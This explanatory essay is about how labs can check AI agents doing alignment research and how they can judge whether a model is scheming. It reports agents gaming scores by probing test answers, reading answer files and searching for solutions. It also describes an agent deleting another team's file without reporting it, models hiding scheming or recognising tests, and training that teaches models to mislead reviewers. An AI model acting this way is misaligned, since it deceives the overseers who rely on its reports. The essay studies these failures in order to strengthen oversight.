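Much of AI research has a score to improve but no right answer to compare results with. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the study in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap. The weak supervisor, or teacher, stands in for people overseeing AI systems smarter than themselves. It was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and its student, the strong model, had four billion. On the main dataset, the models had to pick the better of two chat answers.

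The score is the share of the gap that a method closes. Say the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% scores 0.97.

The two human researchers had spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked for five days in separate sandboxes, proposing ideas, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent new methods and worked 800 hours in total, while the two people worked perhaps 110, assuming eight-hour days. Still, an agent-hour cost only about $22, so a lab could easily afford the extra hours.

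People did the less well-defined work before the agents started. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. People also built the datasets and gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

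The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some trained many copies with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries, but the team could do so only because it inspected the methods as well as the scores.

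The agents could submit as many times as they liked, so even a method that didn't cheat was in effect tuned to the test. Results on fresh data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production. The team tried only one idea, and suspects that its simple way of reading the model's preferences caused the weak result. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can improve a well-built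 score, but weak evidence about whether their methods are useful in a real model.

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), included better checks from the start. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. They worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the unseen benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the tests with conversations and larger models gave similar results in almost every case. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers also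 detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

### Judging what to do next

Research also depends on decisions that no one can score at the time, such as whether to drop an idea. Anthropic tested such decisions using 129 research sessions, and a Claude judge preferred the best model's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. With so few sessions, the 95% range is roughly 56% to 72%.

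In all of those moments, the researcher was about to take a detour. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates hold generally, the model's suggestion would be rated better half the time only for a researcher who took a detour more than two-thirds of the time.

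The judge, itself a Claude model, is another reason for doubt. It could see how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might also have failed. AI judges can also be sensitive to presentation. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that many models change their answer when the order of two options is swapped. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders, which is an easy precaution for any lab using AI judges.

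*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided the problem of untried suggestions by running the experiments. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempt on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

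These tasks had fast, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks and tested two older models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the second figure understates how the model would compare under equal conditions, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. Still, we would expect such a drop if the models depend on a clear score.

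The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a change that has no effect will still beat the old version by a point or more in about one in four single-run comparisons. A reviewer can catch these false improvements by asking for repeat runs.

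None of these studies tested whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Chandra and colleagues say that when they asked agents for new physics problems, the agents focused on details a person might find uninteresting. They say they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

### Five jobs and how far to trust the checks

| Job | Best available check | What it misses | How far to rely on it |
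|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker, and an expert who reads the formal statement and its assumptions | Credit, and why the result is true | Almost completely |
| Faster training routine | Fixed tests the agent can't alter, then a longer trial | Faults that appear only at full scale | Heavily at the scale tested, less beyond it |
| Data analysis | A rerun from the raw data, then a test on new data | Bad data, or a badly chosen question | Heavily for the calculation, moderately for the conclusion |
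| Claim that an honesty test generalises | Several unseen tests, simulated conversations and larger models | Situations nobody can safely create | Moderately for similar models, very little for much more capable ones |
| Research agenda | Independent experts and small pilot studies | What the rejected directions would have found | As a source of proposals only |

Data analysis looks easier to check than it is. Suppose an agent has to explain why a model does badly on long documents. It splits the data in 20 ways and reports the one split that shows a statistically significant difference. Even if no real difference exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will be significant at the usual 5% level. A colleague who reruns the reported analysis will get the same result and may feel reassured. To prevent this, the lab can let the agent explore half of the data, make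 it commit to one test, and run that test on the other half. The chance of a false positive is then back to 5%.

A full record of the agent's attempts would also expose the problem, but such records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A lab can easily fix this internally by keeping the traces itself.

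The work of Chen and colleagues shows that good checks exist for a modest version of the honesty claim. A lab could fairly conclude that a training method makes small models lie less under the kinds of pressure it tested. But the lab wants to establish that the next model will be honest even when lying would benefit it and nobody could tell. This stronger claim is hard to supervise, however much computing power the lab has. One might try to train agents to assess it by having them predict the results of existing honesty tests, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that such training is no better than the tests themselves. Adding more tests helps less than their number suggests if they all miss the same kinds of dishonesty.

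A research agenda is even harder to check, because it requires judging both whether each direction is worthwhile and whether the whole is broad enough. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results, but this doesn't show that agents can set the direction themselves, because people had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the models' training data ended, so that the examiner knows the outcome but the agent doesn't. That would help with choices between directions that somebody pursued, but it can't show what a lab would have learned from the ones everybody turned down.

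## Reviewing a single AI-generated result

Even when good checks exist for a result, someone has to carry them out, and the order matters. In a hypothetical case, an agent reports that filtering the training data has cut a small model's rate of false answers from 12% to 9%, and the lab has to decide whether to use the filter for its next model.

### The review, step by step

The review begins before the agent starts work, when the researcher writes down the claim, the test and the result that would count as failure. Without a written test, the agent can report whichever measure looks best. Here the claim might be a fall of at least two percentage points on 2,000 questions the agent has never seen, with both models trained for equally long. With only 500 questions, an observed fall of three points would be compatible with anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of one. With 2,000, the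 range narrows to a fall of roughly one to five points.

When the agent has finished, the reviewer reads the data, code and logs before the agent's summary. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In the filter case, the reviewer can read a random sample of the deleted documents, compare the two configuration files and count the training runs. If the agent ran 14 and reports two, the other 12 need an explanation. Before approving the result, the reviewer should also wait for the lab's monitoring software to check the session, because it may do so only after the session ends and could raise an alert then.

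Next, the reviewer reruns the experiment from the raw data in a fresh folder. This exposes results that depended on a leftover file or a single lucky run, but it repeats any mistake in the design. So the reviewer also varies the conditions, using new random seeds, a larger model, a different grader and questions by a different author. It helps to decide beforehand which of these changes the effect should survive. If the improvement disappears with a new grader, the filter may have changed only the style of the answers.

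The reviewer then looks for ways to get the same score without making the model more truthful. One way is for the model to decline questions, because a declined question doesn't count as a false answer. If the new model declines 500 of the 2,000 questions and gets 12% of the rest wrong, it gives 180 false answers, which is 9% of the total. The agent's figure is then correct, but the model is no more accurate than before on the questions it answers.

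Real agents often find shortcuts like this. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer in the test's own files. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would not have noticed the cheating.

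Reading the logs doesn't always reveal cheating either. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it, and so adds shortcuts to the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. A lab could do the same by leaving a fake answer file within an agent's reach and recording whether the agent opens it.

After that, someone who had no part in the work tries to refute the claim. They get the claim and the raw material, but not the agent's summary or the first reviewer's opinion, and the lab credits them for finding a flaw.

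Finally, the reviewer records what nobody checked. For the filter, that might include larger models, languages other than English, and conversations with more than one question. The list takes ten minutes to write, and it could stop another team from assuming that a result from a small model tested in English also applies to the lab's next product.

All this might take a day or two of someone's time, plus computing. A lab can't do that for every chart an agent draws, but it can for a result that will change how it trains a model.

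### How reviewers go wrong

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. They miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow the machine even when better evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias* (Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied airline pilots flying simulated routes with automated aids. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

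In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick did find that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The evidence is mixed and comes from cockpit-style tasks, but it gives a lab some reason to judge reviewers on the errors they let through rather than on how many results they approve in a day.

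A compulsory approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the output. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly researchers and students, to use CoSLR, an AI system for literature reviews, for about 15 minutes. CoSLR stops at several points until a person confirms its output. Afterwards, 22 of the 63 (35%) rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected CoSLR to save them more time tended to trust it more.

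These are attitudes after a short trial. Nobody observed whether the participants skipped any checks, and some may have thought the question meant checks beyond the compulsory ones. But participants could pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort from the reviewer where an error would do the most damage, for example by having them open a cited source or compare specific claims with the evidence.

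Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading, and relying on AI can make that harder. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and diagnose errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

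How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, that found the opposite overall effect. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts.

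AI doesn't always reduce understanding, but in both trials the people who let it do the work for them tended to do worse. Both trials studied learners, whereas an expert reviewing work in a familiar field may have enough knowledge to rely on, at least for a few years.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. A lab that asks a colleague for an independent refutation may therefore get AI output without knowing it.

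The advice to read the logs first rests on weaker evidence. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe "rationale-anchored review", in which a reviewer receives an agent's code and explanation together, and so confirms that the two match instead of judging the code independently. They argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do this.

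The researchers derived the pattern by analysing a typical lab reconstructed from public documents, and they say they haven't confirmed it in practice. It is plausible, and a lab could easily test it by giving half its reviewers the explanation first and the other half the logs first, and comparing how many known errors each group finds. In the meantime, reviewers can read in the safer order with almost no extra effort.

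### Why people may miss more errors in AI work

People also make mistakes when they review each other's research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to catch, partly because developers train models on human approval. Training makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, because reviewers rate them low, but work with errors they miss gets the same rating as correct work.

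An agent might make 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 70 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, the agent makes only 30 errors, but reviewers still miss 20 of them. The share of errors they miss has risen from a fifth to two-thirds. Reviewers also now find 10 errors instead of 80, so they may conclude that the agent hardly needs checking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and others, provides some direct evidence for this argument. The study tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model received this kind of training. The training made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the model did not improve at either task. The models were much weaker than today's and the judges had only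 a few minutes per answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a lab's own reviewers.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The weak-to-strong study offers partial evidence for this claim, since the score-raising tricks in it surprised the researchers, though they caught them. It remains open whether reviewers miss unexpected failures more often than ordinary human mistakes.

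The remaining worry is that some arguments may be too hard for any human to review because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns drawn from more data than a person could read. This is a prediction about much more capable systems. The closest current examples are AI-written proofs that mathematicians struggle to read, but software can check those. Nobody has a comparable checker for arguments that a model is safe, so the worry is worth taking seriously for those arguments even without a documented case.

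Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than reviewed human research. To find out, someone would have to give the same reviewers comparable AI and human research and count the errors they miss.

### Automated reviewers and shared blind spots

AI can check the work as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of these bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching even a third is valuable.

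Anthropic doesn't say, though, how often the reviewer would have objected to good code, and a reviewer that objected to everything would have caught every bug. The analysis also covers only bugs that eventually caused an incident. People tend to notice a bug in a website when something stops working, while a flawed experiment can go unnoticed for years. And Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the result mostly concerns AI checking human work, whereas a lab that delegates its research to AI needs to know how well AI checks work done by AI.

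AI judges seem to do well at detecting obvious cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests brought little further improvement. This is consistent with Efroni's warning if the judges fail mainly on ambiguous cases, which are also where a lab most wants help.

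A second AI opinion adds less when both systems tend to miss the same errors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30 of every 100 errors. If a second reviewer missed 30% independently, only nine errors would get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and 20 of the 30 missed errors come from a false belief built into the model, the copy can catch most of the other ten and about 21 errors still get through. Adding ten more copies would still leave the 20 errors caused by the false belief.

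All the copies would also approve those 20 results, and a manager who sees a dozen approvals may feel more confident than one who sees a single approval. The problem is worst when the same model did the original work, since the belief that caused the error also stops the reviewer from noticing it.

Using a second model from another company should help, though the two have probably learned from much of the same text. Asking the second model "Is this result sound?" invites agreement with the write-up, so it also helps to give it only the raw data and the question and have it reach its own answer. A person can then start by looking at where the two answers differ. This check is easy to add to the search for shortcuts, but it can't replace the person who tries to refute the claim.

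### Cheating rates in tests and in the lab

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends partly on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested as of early December 2026:

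| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job as cheating. It describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 60% clearly isn't.

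A lab still can't take these rates as estimates for its own research, because they are averages over 25 scenarios. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8%. If the lab's work resembles that one scenario, the relevant rate is 20%.

Instructions also change the cheating rate. In the tests by Kouremetis, the strictest warning against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some warnings, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A lab's prompts will differ from Gray Swan's, and its agents may cheat in different ways.

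Agents also seem to cheat more when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of difficult tasks. Many research problems turn out to have no solution, and the agent doesn't know which ones.

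Apparent successes on hard problems would deserve more suspicion than those on easy ones, even if the agent cheated equally often on both. Suppose an agent cheats in 4% of runs and every cheat looks like a success. On a task it solves honestly 30% of the time, about 12% of its apparent successes are fake. On a task it solves honestly only 4% of the time, half are fake. A surprising breakthrough therefore needs closer review than a routine improvement from the same model.

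### The disputed CRISPR-like discovery

CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. A reviewer would have had to establish what the system does, whether anyone had found it before and how much of the work the agents had done.

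The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October. A reviewer can rerun the database search to confirm that the genes exist and resemble CRISPR genes, but similar sequences are only a clue to what the enzymes do. Biologists have to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory to find out. Until then, a reviewer could approve the claim that the agents had found a CRISPR-like set of genes, but not a claim that it cuts DNA or could edit genes.

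Novelty was harder to judge. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. A search of the published literature could not have found that work. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 automated research systems they examined reported any method for checking novelty.

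Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by either route. A reviewer would need the training-data records and access logs to confirm this. Two groups searching the same databases for relatives of CRISPR could also easily find the same one by coincidence. The agents' discovery would then be independent, but the Copenhagen team could still have made it first.

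Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The number of agents doesn't help to settle this, and neither do the roughly 20,000 hours they worked in total. If a biologist had told them which family of proteins to start from, they could have contributed little to the discovery even though they did nearly all the searching. The reviewer would need to see the instructions people gave and any earlier searches that failed, and to know who picked this system out of the results. If an instruction pointed to the right proteins, the reviewer would also have to ask where that idea came from to judge whether the finding was novel.

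## Combining many results into a judgement that a model is safe

No single study shows whether a new model is safe to use, so somebody has to weigh dozens of them together. A lab can review each result carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from them as a whole.

### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the outcome of this weighing an overall safety assessment. They define it as an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. It can take the form of a structured argument, a long risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. The lab hopes the estimate will show a low risk, but also needs it to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the models rated 1% likely to be scheming are in fact scheming. Labs produce too few generations of models for anyone to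 check this by counting.

The assessment matters more once AI does much of the safety research, because each generation of models then helps to assess the next. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, the lab starts with an agent that people have confirmed isn't scheming. Copies of that agent work with human researchers on making its successor safe and testing it. If the assessment is good enough, the lab deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the model after it.

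People gradually hand more of the work to agents. At first, people set the targets and write the assessment themselves, using experiments that agents ran. Later, the agents invent the measures and draft the assessments, and people act more like a funding body that reads reports on its grants. A small part of this has already happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment.

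Small risks add up over many generations of models. If each assessment left a 1% chance of scheming, and these chances were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of ten successive models was scheming. That model would be helping to assess its successor. Each assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new model's research well enough to assess the model after it.

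### The case for automating safety research

Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer have each proposed something like this plan. Leike mainly argues that judging research is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise agents that do far more work than people could do themselves. Carlsmith would start with experiments, which give researchers feedback, and use the results to make it safer to automate more conceptual work. Clymer points out that people only need agents they can trust to carry on the job, so they don't have to solve every future safety problem themselves.

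All of this is easier if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, because the older model may then be able to do the research needed to make the new one safe.

Doing safety research by hand also has serious risks. If agents speed up capability research in the meantime, safety work will fall further behind. Human researchers share false beliefs too, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. Agents have time for the replications and extra tests that people tend to skip, and they have already found training methods that reduce several kinds of misbehaviour in small models. Bowkis and colleagues argue that labs first need a way to train agents to do the parts of safety research that people judge badly, not that labs should stop automating it.

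Leike's argument is weakest for exactly those parts, because people can't reliably recognise a good answer to a hard-to-supervise task when they see it.

### How honest research can lead to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail while the lab believes it has succeeded, even if none of its agents tried to deceive anyone. They set aside two other ways it could fail. The original agent could be scheming and sabotage the research, or the lab could fail to find a way to make the next model safe, in which case it would at least know that it had a problem.

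Their argument starts from the premise that safety researchers can't measure safety directly, so they have to use proxies such as honesty tests. This is hard to dispute, and it means that an assessment can reach the wrong conclusion even if all its measurements are accurate.

Studies also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory on which an AI system behaves like a character it learned during training. Even if each paper is otherwise sound, all ten could be wrong together if the theory is false, and the lab would then have much less evidence than it seems to have.

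The errors may also be correlated for reasons other than the theory. The agents may be copies of the same network, or developers may have trained them against the same reward model (a program that scores answers), in which case they inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect more correlation in AI research than in human research. This is plausible because copies of one model differ less from each other than scientists do, but nobody seems to have measured it for safety research.

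These connections become harder to find as the amount of research grows. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, while 500 papers form almost 125,000. Agents may also start to invent the safety metrics that other agents then try to improve. A flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it.

The last premise is that a wrong assessment may come to light only after deployment, when a scheming model could already have done serious harm. This premise is less absolute than the others, since labs do discover mistakes after deployment without a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Labs can learn a lot from such mistakes. But today's models can do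 only limited harm, and their misaligned behaviour is often easy to catch because they write down what they intend. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on such models may not work on models more capable than people.

The argument shows how a careful lab could deploy a misaligned model while being very confident that it is safe, but not how likely this is. The likelihood would depend on how strongly the errors are correlated.

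### Ten clean studies

A hypothetical example shows how much the correlation matters. Before any testing, a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, and none finds evidence of scheming. Each study had a 95% chance of this result if the model isn't scheming, and a 50% chance if it is.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model would get ten clean results with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A model that isn't scheming would get them with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each figure by the starting probability and then takes the scheming case as a share of the total:

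(0.2 × 0.00098) ÷ (0.2 × 0.00098 + 0.8 × 0.599) ≈ 0.0004

The chance of scheming has fallen from 20% to about 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

Now allow a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten come out clean whatever the truth. The model might recognise that it is being tested, for instance, and behave well for that reason. A scheming model now gets ten clean results with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00098, or about 10.1%. For a model that isn't scheming, the figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.599, or about 63.9%. The calculation becomes:

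(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.639) ≈ 0.038

The remaining chance of scheming is about 3.8%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the studies were worthless. The flaw would produce ten clean results, so seeing them raises the chance that it exists from 10% to about 19%. If it exists, the lab has learned nothing about the model, and the chance of scheming is still 20%. Multiplying 19% by 20% gives 3.8%.

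More studies of the same kind don't help:

| Studies, all clean | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 20 | Below 0.0001% | 5.6% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 19% |

The rise at the bottom of the last column is correct, because even a harmless model should fail about five of 100 studies by chance. If a model passes all 100, a flaw shared by the studies is a much better explanation than luck, so the lab's estimate returns almost to its original 20%.

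For the same reason, nine clean results and one alarm would be more reassuring here than ten clean results, because the alarm would prove that the flaw is absent. The chance of scheming would then drop to about 0.8%. In practice, a flaw might hide only some kinds of scheming, so a lab would still have to investigate the alarm.

Readers of a safety assessment should therefore pay less attention to the number of studies than to what could have made them all wrong. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw would leave a 0.45% chance of scheming, about 11 times the figure for independent studies. The inputs are also guesses. If the lab had started from a 50% chance of scheming, a 10% chance of a shared flaw would leave almost a 14% chance. Readers should distrust any tiny probability reported without an estimate of how likely a shared flaw is and the reasons for that estimate.

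Shared flaws of this kind are plausible. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the possibility that training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

### Ways to reduce shared errors

The most direct remedy is to use different methods and different teams. In the example, the lab could replace its ten similar studies with two groups of five. One group might watch what the model does, while the other looks for signs of deception inside the network. If each group independently has a 10% chance of a flaw, ten clean results leave a 0.6% chance of scheming instead of 3.8%. But if there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that affects both groups, the chance of scheming rises to 1.4%. Two teams of agents that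 run on the same model, or two human teams that learned the same theory, could easily share such a flaw.

A lab can also try its studies on a model organism, which is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. If all ten studies find no problem in a model that is known to scheme, something is wrong with the studies. If several find a problem, a shared flaw is less likely but still possible, because a model that learned to scheme by itself may hide it better than one that researchers trained to scheme.

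Another approach is to map the dependencies between claims with a Bayesian belief network, a method that Bowkis and colleagues mention and that engineers have proposed for safety arguments about other technology. Each claim or assumption is a point in a diagram, with arrows to the claims that depend on it and a probability for each link. For the ten papers, one point would represent the persona selection model, with arrows to all ten. Anyone who lowered its probability would see how the final assessment changed.

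Mapping the dependencies between studies works only for dependencies that somebody has thought of. Some are hard to find even by comparing studies in pairs. If you toss two coins and also note whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also change suddenly. Many safety studies assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do that, all of those studies become unreliable at once, and a map drawn for the previous model is out of date.

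Fewer but more decisive experiments would make the results simpler to combine. Suppose a scheming model had only a 1% chance of passing a certain test, and a harmless model a 99% chance. A pass would then reduce the 20% chance that the model is scheming to about 0.25%. Reviewers could spend all their time looking for flaws in that one test, and they would need to, because a 10% chance of a flaw that lets scheming models pass would raise the figure to 2.7%. The greater difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to build such a good test for scheming.

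A lab also can't solve the problem by having an agent select the most important papers, since it then has to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new results that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those results alone, and the results would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read. But if all the papers shared a mistake, results that reproduced it could still get a perfect score.

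Labs might also train agents on tasks that people can judge, hoping that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Some people expect this to happen by itself as labs train models on a wider range of checkable problems, and they can point to models that already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so training could reward it directly. Nobody can give equally reliable feedback on whether a set of experiments rules out scheming.

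Researchers could study the question using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. Non-experts would train an agent to do a task in, say, advanced chemistry, and chemists would then score its work. This would show whether the agent had learned to do good chemistry or only to convince non-experts. The result would be useful evidence, though success in chemistry wouldn't guarantee success in areas where there are no experts.

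### Debate and other ways to break up a judgement

If a judgement is too hard for a person, it may be possible to divide it into parts that a person can judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Debate is one of the best known, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose it in 2018, also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.

In a debate, one AI system defends a claim and another criticises it. The defender's case might be a deductive argument of 1,000 steps, which is too long for anyone to check. The defender says what the argument has established by the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the error. They then divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, one step is left, and a person only has to decide whether it is valid. If the critic reliably finds real errors, the person can judge the whole argument by checking that one step.

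Other methods use a similar division. In recursive reward modelling, for example, people judge hard tasks with help from AI assistants they have trained on easier tasks.

A safety assessment is difficult to divide in this way because some of the parts still require judgement. One part might be to decide how much can be learned from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model about whether the next model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, whereas the protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Dividing the assessment is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true of safety research is an open question.

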